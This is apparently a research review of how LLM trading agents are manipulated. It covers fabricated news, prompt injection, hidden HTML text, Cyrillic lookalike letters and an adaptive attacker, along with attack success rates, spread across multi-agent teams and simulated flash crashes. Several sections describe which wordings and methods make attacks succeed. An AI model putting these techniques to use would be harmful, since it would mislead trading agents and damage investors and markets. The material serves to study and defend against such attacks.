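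Other reports give different causes. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misread request, and Whale Alert mentions observers who suspected a decimal or interface error. Pash's explanation is more specific and accounts for why the bot sent exactly its full balance, but it relies on his own account. He first suspected a hidden instruction or a hack but concluded it was neither.

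The bot could have got the right number from the purchase receipt. Even a crude comparison would also have revealed the error, because a $300 purchase can't produce tokens worth $450,000. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that software can check a payment like this against a spending cap without working out what the agent intended.

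## Fabricated news and hidden text

Yan and colleagues falsified prices and account records from inside the agents' own software. Misleading an agent with a false story may require only a social media account, because many agents read public posts and news. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from direct tests on trading agents, but few of these tests used recent models.

### The 2013 Associated Press hoax

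False news could move markets long before language models began trading. At 1:07 p.m. New York time on April 23, 2013, a post on the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to the president, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Memmott (2013) reported that a group supporting Syria's then president had claimed responsibility.

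The Dow Jones index fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, then quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The S&P 500 fell 0.93%, which briefly cut its companies' value by $136.5 billion, a Reuters estimate that International Business Times repeated. Investors who kept their shares had no lasting loss, but anyone who sold during the dip had to pay more to buy back in.

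The Associated Press (2013) announced the hack at 1:12 p.m., five minutes after the post. A careful trader could have become suspicious sooner, because the post never appeared on the agency's news wire (DW, *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*).

### False orders and false evidence

Hostile text can contain an instruction, such as to ignore the customer's rules and buy a certain stock, which is known as prompt injection. Hostile text can also contain false evidence, such as an invented report that a chief executive has been arrested. Wang and Saxena call this information injection.

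An agent that sells after a false report of an arrest is following its instructions, which tell it to trade on the news. It would be breaking them if it obeyed a command planted in its inputs. Most defences look for text meant to override the agent's instructions, and a false news story doesn't contain any.

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 study, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, compared the two. Their attacker can post text where the agent will read it but doesn't know which model the agent uses, can't change its software and doesn't control a major news outlet. They measured the attack success rate for each false text A:

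attack success rate = (1/R) Σ 1[πᵣ(m, x + A) ≠ π₀(m, x)]

Here m is the market snapshot, x is the ordinary news and R is the number of attacked runs. The agent's decision is π₀ without the false text and πᵣ in attacked run r. The formula is the flip rate applied to hostile inputs. It counts any change in the action or the number of shares, even one the attacker didn't want.

### Success rates of 14% and 62%

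Wang and Saxena wrote 62 templates for false evidence. Of these, 25 were based on ways of misleading an agent and 37 on events that move prices, such as mergers and investigations. For the main comparison, they ran the first 25, plus another 20 containing instructions, ten times each on 15 US stocks. Including follow-up tests, the study covered about 10,000 decisions.

| Text added to the agent's news | Decisions that changed |
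|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Fake agreement between several sources | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A claim that the market's mood has changed | 51% |
| All false evidence | 62% |
| Orders to the agent | 14% |

Random variation doesn't explain these changes, because no decision changed when Wang and Saxena repeated the clean runs 150 times. Two templates, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief's resignation, changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. They still changed it every time on the three stocks where Wang and Saxena added as many as 240 other headlines, though none of those headlines contradicted the false story. The agent's decisions did depend on which company a story named, since stories that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

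The 14% figure is slightly too low as a measure of planted orders, because a quarter of the order templates tried to make the agent misuse tools and this agent had no tools. Without those templates, it is 16%.

More importantly, the result may not apply to other agents. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which GPT-4.1 models acted as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager. When a tenth of the news was fabricated, the attack succeeded on 19% to 22% of the days when it could have changed the decision. When a tenth of the social media posts contained planted instructions, it succeeded on 24% to 30%. The difference was not statistically significant, so fabricated news had no clear advantage here.

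Na and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the system took the action the attacker wanted, but this stricter rule explains little of the gap. In Wang and Saxena's test of event-based stories, 55% of decisions changed, and 87% of those changes were in the intended direction, so about 48% of decisions would still count as successful attacks under that rule. The gap more likely comes from the stronger models, the extra roles that reviewed the news, and the real articles that surrounded the false ones.

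### Named sources and urgent wording

When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the story about the arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim did not change. Describing the report as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%, and the length of the story made little difference.

The test ran each wording only five times, on a single stock, so it shows that wording can determine the outcome but not how often it does. Wang and Saxena also cite a study by Lu and Zhang in which the claimed publisher made no difference to models that forecast events.

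An attacker can easily add a source and an urgent phrase to any story. A filter that blocks stories with these features would also block real breaking news.

### The trade the agent was about to make

The fake panel of indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. The panel imitated signs that the price would rise, which could prompt an agent to buy but gave it no reason to abandon a purchase it had already planned. At least part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts a fake as a failure when it agrees with the agent's plan.

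False events changed 69% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held off buying and 100% when it would otherwise have bought. The first figure comes from ten stocks and the second from five others, all on one date, so some of the difference may come from the stocks themselves.

The scoring was also misleading when the agent already owned the stock. None of eight attacks changed its decision, but this doesn't show that it resisted them, because it had already decided to sell.

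Good news was usually more effective than bad. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions and one of weak earnings changed 22%, probably because most of the agents had no shares to sell. Across five stocks, the average success rate was 70% when the customer chose aggressive mode and 28% in conservative mode. Conservative mode protected the agent completely on the three stocks it had planned to leave alone, but not at all on the two it had planned to buy.

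### Results by model

The main test used only GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. Wang and Saxena then tried five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4o, also from 2024, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Model | False event | Change of mood | Fake indicators | Fake agreement | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
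| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o rejected the fake indicators, which it could compare with the real ones in its prompt, but it had nothing to check a false report of an arrest against. GPT-5 never acted on that report for the two stocks it had planned to leave alone, but often did for the other three. Each figure covers only five stocks, so the differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on individual attacks could easily be due to the choice of stocks.

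In these tests, the false text came at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. A real attacker wouldn't add such a label, so Wang and Saxena also placed false stories at the top of the news as ordinary headlines:

| Model | Marked as adversarial | Blended into the news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
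| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked story but acted on nearly half of the same stories when they were unmarked and blended in with the rest of its input. A firm that tested it only with marked stories would have thought it immune. The stories' position changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference. The test covered three stocks and used the 12 event-based templates that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so the rates for ordinary false stories would probably be lower.

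The Claude and Gemini models date from early 2026 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025.

### Old hoaxes and newer models

Wang and Saxena tested three newer models in their September 2026 review, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Each model managed 300 shares and read either no news or one headline. When the headline was an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time.

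They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets:

| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna sold | DeepSeek V4 Flash sold | Gemini 3.5 Flash sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press post, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Fake post from the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

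Whether Luna sold on fabricated news evidently depended on the kind of report. It held its shares in 318 of the 324 decisions on the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes, and its stated reason was usually that the report needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the fake Emulex press release, which in 2000 had cut the company's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

In their version of the Associated Press hoax, Wang and Saxena replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". When they restored the name, Gemini sold 28% of the time instead of 96%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini probably remembered the event rather than judging whether the report was plausible. A test that repeats famous hoaxes word for word will therefore make some models look more careful than they are.

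### Text that people can't see

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested headline changes that a human reader wouldn't notice. Their attacker can alter the headlines about one stock on one day, for example by being a dishonest editor or intercepting the news on its way to the trading system. This takes more access than posting a story, but the attacker can't alter the prices or the trading software.

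One of the two methods tested replaces letters in the company's name with Cyrillic lookalikes, so that the model can't match the headline to a stock. The other adds negative words to the headline's web code, where the model reads them but a browser doesn't display them.

The target was simpler than most LLM trading agents. A language model matched each headline to a stock and scored the headline as good or bad news. A fixed formula then combined that score with a price forecast to choose the trade. The system managed $1 million in ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. With clean headlines and FinBERT, a small language model built for financial text, it earned 19.2%.

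Rizvani and colleagues then ran thousands of simulations, each with an attack on one stock on one day. The lookalike letters lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points and the hidden words by 3.2. The worst attack, on Tesla headlines on February 28, 2024, lowered the return by 17.7 points, to about 1.5%. Rizvani and colleagues describe this as a loss of annual return, although they measured it over the full 14 months.

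The worst case reflects the trading system more than the headlines, because one changed trade altered how much cash the system had for later trades, and the effects built up over the following year. The same kind of attack on Nvidia one day later raised the return by 4.6 points.

The lookalike letters also didn't make the system believe anything false. They made it miss real news, so this attack produces an incomplete input.

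Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other models. These are four of the results for lookalike letters:

| Model | Headlines matched correctly, clean | Headlines matched correctly, altered | Average change in return, up or down | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% | 88% | 0.5 points | −2.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 50% | 2.0 points | −7.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 12% | 3.8 points | −15.0 points |
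| FinBERT | 90% | 1% | 4.5 points | −17.7 points |

OpenAI's o3, from 2025, often recognized the Cyrillic letters and corrected them. The models trained for finance earned the most with clean headlines but were among the most vulnerable to both attacks. Hidden words affected o3 more than the Cyrillic letters did, reversing its judgment of 40% of headlines, compared with 43% for GPT-5 and 85% for FinLLaMA, another finance model.

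Ordinary code can remove much of this problem. A small program that changed the Cyrillic lookalikes back to Latin letters stopped that attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. It can't convert every lookalike symbol, because some have legitimate uses in headlines. Developers can't assume that their tools already do this work, since only one of four popular web scrapers removed hidden text and none corrected lookalike letters.

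Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance professionals, and 24 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a bad trade. The researchers approached the participants themselves, so the sample may not represent the industry. Cleaning the text does not stop a false story written in ordinary, visible words.

### An attacker that learns from the agent

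An attacker who sees how the agent reacts can improve the false stories over time. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. It makes small changes to real articles, such as altering a figure, reversing a trend or giving a different cause for a price move. It discards versions that differ too much from the original or that a detector would catch, and it more often uses the kinds of change that have worked before.

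This attacker has far more access than Wang and Saxena's. It learns the agent's returns and which of the attacker's changes altered a decision. It can also add text to the agent's instructions to make the agent overconfident or more loss-averse.

Liu and colleagues tested an agent trading bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023. Their attack, which fed the agent false news and changed its instructions, altered 16 of its 60 decisions (26.67%). On average, 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were false. (*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes the 69% as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision, which is a different quantity.) Without the instruction changes, the attack still altered 14 decisions, so most of its effect came from the false news.

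Adding a summary of recent and historical price patterns reduced the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11 out of 60. The summary might help an agent notice that a story doesn't fit the market, but a difference of five decisions could be chance.

The attacks did not consistently lower the agent's returns. It earned 23.5% with clean news and 22.3% under AutoRedTrader's attack. With three other methods of generating false news, which changed fewer of its decisions, it earned between 40% and 53%, presumably because the changed trades happened to suit a rising market.

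### If the news were true

The main objection to these studies is that a changed decision isn't necessarily an error. If a company's chief executive really has been arrested, selling the shares may be right, and an agent that ignored the report would be a poor trader. The attack success rate would give an agent the same score for acting on a true report as for acting on a false one.

Selling can be reasonable even when the report is probably false. Suppose an agent owns 100 shares of Norwell Pumps, and a report of an arrest has pushed the price from $50 to $47. If the report is true, the price will fall to $40, and if it is false, the price will return to $50. Selling now saves $700 in the first case and costs $300 in the second. With p as the probability that the report is true, the agent should sell if:

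700p > 300(1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above 30%. An agent that thinks the report has a 60% chance of being false should therefore still sell.

The objection doesn't apply to every changed decision. GPT-4.1-mini acted on 70% of the stories marked as adversarial, which is a mistake whether or not the event happened. It is also a mistake for an agent to accept a fake panel of indicators when the real ones are in its prompt, because it has the information to reject the fake. The objection is strongest for the most effective attack, the specific false event, because the agent had no way to check it.

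### Testing true and false stories together

A tester can answer the objection by using pairs of stories with the same wording, one true and one false, and measuring the difference in response:

D = share of true stories acted on − share of false stories acted on

As with the paired tasks in *AGENTABSTAIN*, an agent that responds to every story in the same way scores zero.

An agent that sees only the text can score above zero only by luck, because the two stories are identical. The tester therefore has to give the agent something to check, such as a database of company filings that records the true event but not the false one. The tester can also include true stories that no other source has confirmed yet, and could count a small order or a stated decision to wait as correct for those stories.

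Asking a model whether a story sounds false is a poor substitute for checking its source. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), forecasting models judged fabricated and genuine articles one at a time and couldn't tell them apart. Discarding every article they flagged would have removed a third or more of the genuine news. When fabricated stories are rare, most of the articles such a filter discards are genuine.

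Wang and Saxena therefore recommend comparing defences at the same false-alarm rate, the share of decisions on genuine news that a defence blocks or distorts. A defence that halves the attack success rate is valuable if it affects 5% of those decisions, but much less so if it affects 40%. Their attack tests didn't include matched true stories, so the 62% measures how strongly the agent reacted to unverified news, not how well it distinguished true news from false.

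An agent can also raise a false alarm by treating unimportant news as important. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) estimated how often agents did this:

| Model | Unimportant items treated as important |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.9% |

Terra and Luna judged important events with almost equal accuracy (63.8% and 63.4%), but Luna raised nearly three times as many false alarms. Almost all the errors involved recent articles, including repeated announcements and stories that added nothing new. The rates are approximate. The unimportant items were also not fabricated, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a model can resist a false story.

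### Checking the source

Waiting for confirmation costs money if the news is true and the price moves in the meantime. *Track or Follow?* (2026) found that an AI system's judgments of financial news were most closely related to price changes on the day of the event and had almost no relationship to price changes from the next day on. An agent that takes a day to confirm a story will probably miss most of the price change, but one that takes a few minutes may not. In 2013, the Associated Press corrected the false report within five minutes.

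Some agents lose little by waiting to act on news, because they don't benefit from it. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents received headlines about the wrong companies, with the names changed to match. Their returns were 2.2 percentage points lower than with the right headlines, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions in the normal runs, yet the content of the headlines didn't measurably improve their choices. These results are averages over ordinary news, and an agent that ignored a true report of fraud could still lose a lot on one stock.

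Confirming who published a story does not establish that it is true. The 2013 hoax came from the Associated Press's real account, so checking the account's identity would not have exposed it, but looking for the story on the agency's wire would have raised doubts. Digital signatures have the same limitation, according to Wang and Saxena.

An agent also needs sources that obtained the information independently. Counting them isn't enough, because several websites repeating the same post count as one. In Wang and Saxena's main test, one false text claiming that several sources agreed changed 62% of decisions.

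None of the 15 academic designs in Wang and Saxena's review records where a story came from or requires a second source. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, studies of manipulated inputs also rarely record which inputs each decision used and where they came from. Without that record, an investigator can't tell whether the agent made a bad trade because of a false story or would have made it anyway.

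## How one bad input spreads between agents and across a market

An agent that believes a false headline loses its customer's money and can also pass the claim to other agents, since many trading systems divide the work among several. Agents belonging to different customers may read the same headline and sell the same stock within minutes, which moves the price for everyone. The evidence on teams of agents comes from backtests, and the evidence on whole markets comes mostly from simulations.

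### Chains, hierarchies, debates and votes

In a chain, each agent passes a summary to the next. For example, a news analyst writes for a risk reviewer, who writes for the trader. In a hierarchy, several analysts work separately and report to one agent that combines their views. In a debate, the analysts read and answer each other's arguments before a trader decides. Some systems have no final trader and decide by majority vote.

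Suppose someone posts anonymously that the chief executive of Norwell Pumps has been arrested. The social media analyst writes that users are reporting an arrest. A careful reviewer looks for the story elsewhere, finds nothing and tells the trader that it is unconfirmed. But if the reviewer is careless and writes "following the chief executive's arrest", the trader receives the rumour as fact. In a debate, three analysts may repeat the claim, so the trader sees three opinions based on the same post.

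### Poisoned posts in a team of analysts

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, fed negative social media posts to GPT-4o-mini agents trading Apple shares in November 2021. In the basic team, one analyst read social media, another read news and another studied company figures. A coordinator combined their reports, and a risk controller checked the result. The attacker's posts made up between 15% and 75% of those the social media analyst read. Sua and colleagues then rearranged the agents and measured how far the attack changed the month's return, in percentage points:

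| Structure | 15% of posts false | 45% false | 75% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent doing everything | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Two coordinators who compare views | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| One coordinator for buying, one for selling | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators, each covering two analysts | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

The last two designs made disagreements visible. With three coordinators, one coordinator apparently covered only news and company figures, and its forecasts barely changed. The agent that combined the three views could then give less weight to the other two coordinators.

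The results were broadly similar with a small Qwen model, except that when 75% of the posts were false, the team with a single coordinator lost more than the lone agent (6.1 points versus 4.7). Having several analysts therefore doesn't guarantee protection.

The test covered only Apple's stock, in a single month. The price rose that month, so the negative posts probably did most of their harm by keeping the agents from owning enough shares. If the price had fallen, the same posts could have raised returns. The attacker also reached only one of the three analysts, so the teams still had two clean sources to compare with the false one.

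### When a vote protects

Na and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion. Na and colleagues tested four structures on bitcoin and four large US stocks in the first quarter of 2026. Each had three analysts, covering market data, social media and news. With GPT-4.1 models and a tenth of the news fabricated, the attacker got the intended trade on this share of the days when the decision could have changed:

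| Structure | Attacker wants a sale | Attacker wants a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent reads all the reports and decides | 5.6% | 23.6% |

Majority voting was the best defence against false bad news and the worst against false good news. With three analysts, two votes make a majority, so one false vote to buy changes nothing if both uncorrupted analysts vote to hold, but it decides the outcome if one of them is already voting to buy. At least one uncorrupted analyst was already voting to buy on 44.6% of the days in question, almost the same as the attack's success rate. When Na and colleagues corrupted two of the three analysts' inputs, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

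A vote therefore offers little protection against a false story that supports what other analysts already think. Results also depend on the model. With Qwen3-235B, fabricated bad news succeeded 29.0% of the time when analysts revised their reports and 4.1% under a vote, so the revisions may have spread the story instead of weakening it.

All the teams still resisted attacks better than a lone agent. Across three kinds of attack aimed at a purchase, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 70% of the time against the lone agent and 29% to 48% of the time against the teams. With Qwen, they succeeded 88% of the time against the lone agent and 60% to 82% of the time against the teams.

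No arrangement of agents helps much if the attacker reaches the agent that makes the final decision. In a fuller version of the system, Na and colleagues put a false override into the risk manager's input, and the attack succeeded on at least 95% of days. When they turned one of the two debating researcher agents into an advocate for the attacker, the attack succeeded on 42% to 53% of days. Both attacks require access to the system itself.

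### Hierarchy against debate

In their October 2026 study, Wang and Saxena sent the same false texts to a lone agent and to three kinds of team. They used eight stocks, one text for each type of attack and five repeats. The table shows how often the action changed:

| False text | Lone agent | Chain | Hierarchy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific false event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Change of mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
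| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Fake indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Fake agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| All | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

In the debates, the analysts exchanged views for two rounds, and the trader acted on their apparent agreement. In the hierarchy, the combining agent compared the false story with the analysts' separate assessments and the real indicators, so its summary for the trader cast more doubt on the story. The story still appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run of all three teams. The hierarchy worked because the trader declined to act on the story rather than because an earlier agent removed it.

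A team that almost never trades would also get a low score. To check for this, Wang and Saxena compared each team's decisions with its own clean decisions, and the scores were 10% for the hierarchy, 31% for the chain and 84% for the debate. But the hierarchy and the lone agent each traded only one of the eight stocks in the clean runs, so the check could miss a small difference in their willingness to trade. Like the tests on a lone agent, these tests included no matching true stories, so the hierarchy might ignore a real arrest too.

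The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sua and colleagues got good results from a kind of debate in which two coordinators had fixed and opposite jobs. The analysts in Wang and Saxena's teams, by contrast, were free to converge and all read the same feed. Someone building a team can give its members separate sources, assign one of them to argue the other side, and keep the word "unconfirmed" attached to a claim until it reaches the trader.

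### Why separate agents make the same mistake

When many people misjudge a stock independently, some buy too much, others sell too much, and the errors mostly cancel. Shared errors don't. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula for the variance of the average error:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. An agent's error is the part of its trade not explained by the gap between the stock's price and its true value. The first term shrinks as agents join the market, but the second stays the same.

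Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for one model, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. Pairs of more capable models also behaved more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference to similarity. The link with capability needs a larger test, because seven models produce only 21 overlapping pairs.

Ross and colleagues then put Claude and Gemini models into a simulated market and told them the stock's fair value. With ordinary commentary, every order pushed the price towards that value, and prices became more accurate as the models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When every agent read comments claiming that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high, only 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price towards it. In a market made up only of these agents, the pricing error was five to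 seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions.

### The simulated market in FARSIGHT

In their September 2026 review, which presents a framework called FARSIGHT, Wang and Saxena examined what happens when such agents sell together. As described earlier, three models usually sold on a false report of an investigation. Wang and Saxena found that the models' sell orders covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares each agent held.

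The models also reacted differently when prices fell without any news. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

Wang and Saxena used these rates to drive agents in a simulated market for one stock with a constant true value of $100. Each second, the price changes as follows:

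price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The price impact λ starts at $0.0004 a share and can rise fivefold when the market is volatile. Value traders know the true value is $100 and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below it. If other traders sell S shares a second, the price settles about S/80 dollars below the true value.

If one seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should fall by about $2.50. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6%. A group of 400 agents holds the same total number of shares, but each agent makes a decision every four minutes, the time a popular open-source trading system took in its fastest setting. If they all sell within one four-minute cycle, they sell 500 shares a second, and the price should fall by about $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, at about 9.6%, mainly because λ rose as the market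 became volatile.

### Crashes caused and crashes made worse

Wang and Saxena defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% below the true value within the hour. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs. The rate was 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 300 or more. The other models' rates were similar. An attacker who had bet on a fall could have profited without hacking any agent.

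The average deepest fall with 400 agents depended on the model and on what started the selling:

| Agents | False headline | Moderate sale by another trader | Large sale by another trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

The large sale imitates the crash of May 2010, when US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. DeepSeek's agents nearly doubled the depth of the simulated crash because they sold once they were losing money, which lowered the price and led others to sell. None of the inputs were false. Speeding the agents up to one decision a minute deepened the fall from 17.3% to 35.9%.

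True news can cause a similar problem. When the stock's real value dropped by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, so customers whose agents sold near the bottom did worse than those who held.

Among the real hoaxes, the fake Emulex press release from 2000 caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents of any of the three models. The Associated Press hoax caused a crash in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents. It had no effect on a market of Luna agents, which nearly always held their shares.

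### Why the exchange pause did not start

US exchanges have a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which is meant to interrupt sudden falls. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The false headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales were spread over about four minutes, so the five-minute average price fell along with the current price. If a stock drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its five-minute average ends at $96.80 and the lower limit, 5% below that, is $91.96, just under the current price. If the same drop took a few seconds, the limit would still be near $95 and would stop it.

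With the rule in force, 400 DeepSeek agents still pushed the price down by 8.2% after the headline. The large sale did trigger about two pauses per run, but the agents deepened that crash to 12.9%.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Wang and Saxena changed the simulation in several ways, using DeepSeek's selling rates unless the models were mixed. These are the shares of headline runs that ended in a crash:

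| Change | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% |
| λ doesn't rise with volatility | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

The last change matters most because real agents don't share a schedule. With this change, it takes more agents to cause a crash, but 600 agents still caused one in 97% of runs.

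The simulated stock is thinly traded, and crashing a more heavily traded one takes more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the stock in every run. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those customers would all have to own the same stock and have agents that react to the headline in the same way. Unlike the simulated value traders, real ones don't know the stock's true value, so they might buy less after an alarming report, or recognize a hoax and buy more.

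In one check, Luna made live decisions for the agents during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that their own sales had moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as when the simulation used Luna's measured selling rates. This supports using those rates, but the market around the agents was still artificial. The simulation is good evidence that simultaneous selling can cause a crash that the exchange's rule misses, but it only weakly indicates how many real accounts that would take.

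In other simulations, agents did not always destabilize prices. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), prices stayed close to fundamental value when every agent used the same frontier model, while some markets with a mix of models were more volatile. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports severe bubbles with Llama 3.1 70B and almost none with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. Mixing models reduced mispricing in some of that paper's markets but not in others.

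### Buying and selling together in a live market

The best live evidence comes from DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin market where every agent used the same Qwen model. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour, with a peak of 441 purchases in a minute. According to Barton and colleagues, the agents didn't communicate. They read the same market data, and each purchase raised the volume and momentum that other agents saw next. In the largest wave of selling, 438 sales of POOPCOIN came a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

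Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 selling cascades, in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. Ordinary busy periods would produce some of these, because about 300,000 transactions in 12 tokens over 21 days average roughly eight per token every ten minutes.

There is also some evidence that the agents didn't all act alike, since 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. But a period with 100 sales and one purchase would also count. In their later paper, Barton and colleagues report that the agents' portfolios became more alike, with average overlap rising from 0.304 to 0.473 on a scale from 0 to 1. The market was removing tokens during this time, which would have increased the overlap anyway.

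These events show that agents can act together with real money, but no false input started them. Barton and colleagues don't identify a single cause, and human traders also rush into popular tokens. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites Federal Reserve experiments in which LLM agents herded less than people did. The survey found no study that documents coordination between agents at different firms in a live market.

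The same team's second platform shows how a shared display can influence which assets agents trade. Its harness showed agents a list of nine assets: the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most heavily traded. These made up 46.5% of the positions agents opened, compared with 8.9% under random choice. Agents were about 1.75 times as likely to pick the third-largest gainer, which made the list, as the fourth-largest. A false price that put an asset on such a list could lead many agents to pick it at once, even if none of them read any news.

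But agents using the same model don't always make the same trade. When Barton and colleagues replayed scenarios three times without the option to do nothing, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of them, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time in FARSIGHT's test with the investigation headline. Agents may make different trades when the data gives no clear reason to trade, but the same trade when a headline seems to give a strong reason to sell.

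In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank are building a simulated market to compare LLM-based portfolio managers with rule-based ones. The comparison would help show whether LLM agents add to the herding that conventional programs already cause. As of June 4, 2026, BIS had listed the project's aims but no findings.

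## How to measure the damage

A trading agent's decisions can change even when its input stays the same, so if a decision changes after a tester adds a typo, the typo may not have caused the change. The tester has to measure how often decisions change without any change in input before working out how many changes the bad input caused and how much money they could lose.

### Variation between identical runs

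Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaForgeBench*, had six models trade bitcoin once a day through 2025. Each day, the model saw the last 30 days of prices and some common indicators, and had to buy with all its money, sell everything or hold. The team ran each model five times on the same market data with the temperature at zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, so a setting of zero should in theory give the same answer every time. These are the results for five of the models:

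| Model | Matching decisions between two runs | Returns over the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | About −20% to +5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 84% | About −40% to +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | About −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | About −40% to −10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% to 48% | One near −50%, others near zero |

Even two runs of GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, differed on about 43 days of the year. On a second measure in the study, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement is 61%, which would still be the lowest of the group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change a close decision, and that one early change can then affect many later trades. The all-or-nothing rule probably made the returns vary more than they would for an agent that trades in small amounts.

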